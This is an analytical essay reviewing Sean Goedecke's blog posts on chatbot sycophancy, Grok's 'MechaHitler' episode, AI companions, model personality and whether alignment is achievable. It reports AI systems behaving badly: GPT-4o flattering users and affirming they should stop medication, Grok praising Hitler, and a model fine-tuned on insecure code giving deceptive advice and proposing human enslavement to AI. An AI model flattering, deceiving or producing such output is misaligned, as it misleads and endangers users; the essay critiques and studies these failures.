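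The review is fair to most of the arguments, but its summary is more favourable to AI than its body. In the summary, he answers the environmental objection by saying that the vast majority of new power for AI data centres is renewable. Earlier in the post, he reports that Google and Microsoft have each disclosed a 40 to 50% rise in carbon emissions, and that AI companies will take whatever energy they can get. He also declines to discuss the claim that AI is useless, calling it "simply wrong" and telling readers to look around them. He was probably right, but his employer had more at stake in this claim than in any of the others.

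## His views on flattery, model personality, regulation and alignment

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and it began praising users for almost anything. People posted conversations on Twitter in which it agreed that they were prophets sent by God or right to stop taking their medication. On 28 April, Goedecke argued in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that OpenAI had strong reasons to build models like this. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what pleases the user at the expense of what is true or useful. A dark pattern is a product design that leads users to do things they would prefer not to do, such as a subscription that is easy to start but takes a phone call to cancel. He thought a model that keeps people talking by constantly praising them was the same kind of thing.

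### Why models flatter

Goedecke attributes chatbots' flattery first to their training. Developers turn a raw language model into a chatbot partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for answers people rate highly. People rate accurate and relevant answers highly, but they also like flattery, so the model learns both. Competition makes this worse because "arena" rankings depend on which anonymous answers users like most. Goedecke thinks labs that had once encouraged flattery by accident were now doing it on purpose to climb these rankings.

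He found a more immediate cause in a tweet by Mikhail Parakhin about memory, the feature that lets a chatbot retain information about a user between conversations. Parakhin recalled that his team had planned to show users the profiles a model wrote of them, but people took offence at descriptions such as "has narcissistic tendencies". The team hid the profiles, and Parakhin said this reaction was the reason for the extreme sycophancy. Goedecke called the tweet a shockingly upfront disclosure from an insider. But Parakhin had run Bing at Microsoft and was working at Shopify by then, so he was probably not describing decisions he had seen at OpenAI. Goedecke also asked o3, an OpenAI model with memory that had supposedly escaped the sycophancy training, to criticise his personality. Its criticisms were mostly about how he talked to AI, for instance that he was demanding about rephrasing.

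The other incentive is to increase the time users spend chatting. Goedecke compares a flattering chatbot to a feed of short videos, which people open for one clip and leave an hour later. He also describes how flattery could reinforce itself. Someone convinced by ChatGPT that they are a genius publishes a "groundbreaking" blog post, gets ignored, and goes back to ChatGPT for comfort. He compares this to churches that send new converts to knock on doors, knowing that rude strangers will drive them back to the congregation.

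Goedecke took little comfort from the backlash against GPT-4o's flattery. He thought engineers were complaining because the flattery was clumsy, and that they might not notice a model that did it well. He also thought it plausible that the average ChatGPT user loved the new version.

Some Hacker News commenters objected that sycophancy can't be a dark pattern because nobody at the labs intended it. Goedecke replied that a dark pattern can be accidental, since a customer who can't unsubscribe doesn't care whether someone broke the button on purpose. He also thinks the sycophancy is largely deliberate, because it helps labs do well on benchmarks and keep their users. He is right that accidental dark patterns still do harm, but intent matters for the remedy. A company will usually fix a button it broke by accident when someone complains, but it may take a regulator to make it fix one it profits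 from.

### What OpenAI disclosed

The second reply is a claim about OpenAI's motives, and OpenAI published two relevant statements within days. In the first, on 29 April, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the second statement, which Willison covered on 2 May, explained that the update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Goedecke added both statements to his post. He found it most interesting that OpenAI hadn't previously used the thumbs data for reinforcement learning.

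Earlier versions of ChatGPT therefore can't have learned to flatter from users' clicks, contrary to what his post implied, although they could have learned it from the other human ratings that OpenAI used. When OpenAI started to reward the clicks, flattery rose sharply, as his theory predicts. The statement gave less support to Parakhin's story, because OpenAI had seen memory make the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

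The evidence on intent is mixed. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which it would probably not have done if it had wanted that much flattery. But it also disclosed that some of its expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, and that it had launched anyway because its measurements looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI therefore let a measure of users' approval outweigh its testers' doubts. That is close to what Goedecke was worried about, but it was negligence rather than the deliberate policy he alleged.

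The word "first" in his title is harder to defend. In March 2025, a month before his post, Esben Kran and colleagues published DarkBench, a set of 660 prompts that tests chatbots for six dark patterns, including sycophancy, favouring the developer's own products and encouraging users to treat the chatbot as a friend. Sycophancy was the least common of the six, appearing in 13% of the test conversations. It was arguably the first of them to alarm the general public, because of the GPT-4o update. Goedecke himself later suggested another dark pattern, in which the model ends an answer with a teaser for something else it could do.

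### Grok and personality space

In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler" on Twitter and suggested Hitler as the right person to deal with "anti-white hate". In *Mecha-Hitler, Grok, and why it's so hard*, Goedecke treated this as the same kind of failure as the GPT-4o update. OpenAI had wanted a model that made users feel good, and Musk had wanted a more right-wing Grok, but both models went much further than intended. Goedecke thought this showed how hard it is to align an AI system, which means getting it to behave as its developers and users intend.

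His explanation is that developers discover a model's personality more than they make it. The raw model has learned from text by and about every kind of person, and can imitate any of them. Further training narrows this "personality space", and the system prompt, the instructions a company puts ahead of every conversation, narrows it again to one recognisable character. Developers can choose a direction to push in, but they don't control which traits lie close together. Goedecke cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on thousands of examples of insecure code. The model also began to give deceptive advice, praise Nazis and suggest that people should be slaves to AI, though nobody had trained it to do this.

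He thinks this is why it's hard to make a model slightly right-wing, and he sees the same problem in the other direction. In February 2024, Google's image generator showed diverse groups of people so consistently that it routinely drew black Nazis. He also worries that Grok's problem could reinforce itself, because news stories about its outbursts end up in the training text for later versions.

Goedecke guessed at the causes of two Grok failures. He blamed a change to the system prompt for Grok bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations in May, and xAI had already said that someone had altered the prompt without authorisation. He guessed that the July outburst came mainly from RLHF, and partly from the prompt, because the behaviour seemed too extreme for instructions alone. xAI later said the cause was a software change that had restored old instructions, not the underlying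 model. Those instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to match the tone of the posts it was answering.

That makes Grok a poor example of training that overshoots, though a few careless instructions produced a character nobody at the company wanted. The insecure-code experiment is much better evidence for his theory, because the researchers controlled what the model learned.

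### The case for regulating companions

Later that month xAI gave Grok a "companions" mode, whose default female character was a sexy anime girl. In *The case for regulating AI companions*, Goedecke called this the first direct attempt by a major lab to enter a market he had assumed they would all avoid. Users of Character.ai, a site for creating and sharing chatbots, could already talk to an AI boyfriend or a simulated wife and children. He had written in April that some spent more than ten hours a day there. He thinks a large lab is much more dangerous than a small site because it has the resources to train its models directly on how users behave and learn what keeps them talking.

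In April, Goedecke had called sycophancy largely deliberate. Now he compared companies to language models, because both tend to develop whatever behaviour gets rewarded, including behaviour that no single employee would choose. GPT-4o still flattered people more than o3 did, which Goedecke attributed to their audiences. Professionals used o3 for code and research, where flattery gets in the way, while GPT-4o was the free model for everyone else. This argument is stronger than his April one because it holds whether or not anyone at OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model.

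He was less convincing when he exempted Anthropic and Google on the grounds that most of their users were developers. That claim was doubtful for Google even then, because its Gemini app had hundreds of millions of users.

Goedecke argues that regulation is the usual answer when every company in a market gains by harming its customers. Governments ban cheap but poisonous chemicals and impose building codes, and he thinks they should probably regulate AI products too. He doesn't think they need to regulate AI research to stop a superintelligent AI from taking over the world.

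He states that second opinion in one sentence without arguing for it, although his reasoning about incentives seems to apply to research too. Labs racing to build the most powerful model also gain by skipping safety work, and a takeover would harm far more people than just their customers. He can treat the two cases differently only if he thinks a takeover is very unlikely or that regulating research wouldn't prevent it. He also doesn't say what a law on companions should forbid. Such a law would be hard to draft, because GPT-4o, his main example of a model that feeds people's delusions, was sold as a general assistant, not a companion.

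Goedecke guessed that OpenAI would copy Grok's companions if they made money, and said he would be surprised if Anthropic or Google did. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT users could soon choose a more human-like manner, including one that acted like a friend, and that verified adults could request erotica from December. OpenAI missed the December date. The announcement supports Goedecke's guess about OpenAI's direction, but allowing erotica in a general chatbot is a smaller step than designing a character for lonely people to fall in love with.

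### Should a model act like a person?

In *Giving LLMs a personality is just good engineering*, Goedecke argued that a capable model has to act like a person. He was replying to the writer Nathan Beacom, who proposed in early 2026 that chatbots be made less like people. Beacom wanted Anthropic to stop giving its model a human name, remove its ability to simulate relationships and feelings, and present it as an impressive but imperfect statistical tool.

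Goedecke argues that a raw model is nearly useless because it only continues text. Given a question, it may answer, add more questions or produce gibberish, and it can produce code full of security holes as easily as good code. Developers have to steer it towards the useful part of what it has learned. Since it learned from people writing to and about other people, they do this by giving it the personality of a helpful assistant. Goedecke says he could throw his coffee at the wall, but he doesn't, because he isn't the kind of person who needlessly makes a mess. He says Claude doesn't answer questions with racist abuse for much the same reason.

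Hacker News commenters pointed out that developers can choose how much personality to give a model. Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, is more matter-of-fact than Claude, and OpenAI's Codex models are far more tool-like than its main models. Goedecke agreed, but replied that even these models hold a conversation, offer opinions and suggest what to do next, and that this minimum of personality is the essential part.

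The concession supports much of Beacom's position. If Codex can do difficult work with a thin personality, then a model doesn't need a human name or a show of affection to be capable, and adding them is a product choice. Goedecke guesses that a less human Claude would quickly become less capable, but he offers no test of this. His argument works better against Beacom's stronger demand that a model not simulate choices or opinions at all, because a programmer who asks which of two designs is better wants an opinion.

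Goedecke also says that when AI developers talk about a model's personality or even its soul, they are using technical terms, like a computer's "memory". He had defended such language for a different reason in mid-2025, after the security researcher Halvar Flake argued that words like "ethics" and "goals" mislead people about what is only a function from one sequence of words to another. In *Why we should anthropomorphize LLMs*, Goedecke answered partly that human terms are concise, and that calling GPT-4o "obsequious" is no worse than calling a fictional character unpleasant.

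His other answer was moral. People have often denied that others have a full inner life, as Descartes did with animals, and have usually been wrong. Goedecke doesn't think LLMs have one but isn't certain, so he prefers to err towards empathy. He adds that cruelty to something that seems human is bad for the person being cruel, whether or not it can suffer. This is hard to reconcile with the later comparison to a computer's memory, since people don't worry about being cruel to that.

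### Flattery for clever people

Later in 2026, Goedecke returned to sycophancy in *Advanced AI sycophancy*. He says he doesn't know whether the best models have become less sycophantic overall, though they certainly flatter less openly, or the users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o wouldn't have complained. But he increasingly suspects that models are finding better ways to flatter "smart, neurotic information workers", who dislike open praise. He says such people enjoy criticism they can easily answer, because it lets them feel rigorous as well as right, but not criticism that destroys their argument.

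Goedecke's evidence comes from his own drafts. A model sometimes suggests reordering his argument. If he does and gives the revised draft to a new session of the same model, it may suggest the original order, and this can go on forever. He considers this superficial pushback that he can happily accept or smugly ignore.

A simpler explanation is that he had asked for feedback, and a model trained to be helpful will probably suggest something even when the draft is fine. The order of an argument is often a matter of taste, so two sessions can easily give different advice about it. The episode shows that some of the criticism is worthless, but not that the model offered it to please him.

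He also wonders whether this explains who gets mathematical breakthroughs out of AI. A prompt that only asks the model to think hard gives it nobody to flatter, and it can flatter a genius like the mathematician Terence Tao only with really good objections. A more likely reason is that great mathematicians can tell when a model has made a mistake.

Goedecke says current benchmarks test for obvious sycophancy, such as reinforcing delusions or always taking the user's side. Anthropic's measurements, which Willison quoted in May 2026, are a little broader. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude, when people asked it for personal guidance, was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38%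 of those about spirituality. These figures suggest that Goedecke was wrong in 2025 to think Anthropic would avoid the problem because of its customers.

The classifier would probably miss much of what he describes, though, because a weak objection still counts as pushback. Claude might score lower for dropping the objection as soon as the user answers it, but it should drop the objection if the answer is good. To catch this kind of flattery, a tester has to know that a stronger objection existed and that the model didn't mention it. A tester could plant a serious flaw in a set of essays, vary what the model knows about the author, and count how often it mentions the flaw. If it told proud experts about the flaw less often than it told strangers, that would support Goedecke's claim. Willison defines sycophancy as models telling people only what they want to hear, which already covers an objection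 someone enjoys answering.

### "Impossible in principle"

On 1 November 2026, Goedecke published "Reliably aligning LLMs is impossible in principle". He opens by saying that powerful AI is unpredictable, using the example of a robotic butler that may suddenly decide to kill its owner. In July 2025 he had written only that controlling a model's personality was very hard and that more public failures would follow. The claim in the new title is much stronger because it rules out a solution through better methods.

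The philosopher Marcus Arvan had defended a similar thesis in January 2025 in a Scientific American article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He argued that people can type practically anything into a chatbot, and it can end up in any number of situations, so there is effectively no limit to the patterns of behaviour it might have learned. To be sure that it is aligned, researchers would need to know how it would behave in all those situations, but they can only test some of them. A model that passes every test might still do something terrible in a situation nobody tried.

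This is a good argument against certainty, but developers may not need certainty. The best reply is the main point of Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), although he was criticising a different argument, from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argues that an AI with quite alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter", meaning the situations it will actually encounter.

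Goedecke's account of personality supports Carlsmith's point. Nobody can prove that a human butler will never turn violent, but people trust one whose character they know, and Goedecke thinks a model's personality also limits what it does. But nobody can list in advance all the inputs that matter, especially for a powerful AI that acts on its own in new situations. His post on Grok gives another reason for doubt, since a small change can turn a familiar personality into a very different one. Carlsmith's point therefore refutes the claim that safe AI is impossible in principle, but developers still face a hard practical problem.

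It isn't clear that Goedecke has changed his mind about regulating AI research. The two positions are compatible, because he could believe both that no one can reliably align an LLM and that no LLM will ever be able to take over the world. But his view on regulation would now have to depend entirely on the second belief. In July 2025 he could also have hoped that researchers would learn to control these systems before they became dangerous, but he can't hope for that if he thinks reliable alignment is impossible.
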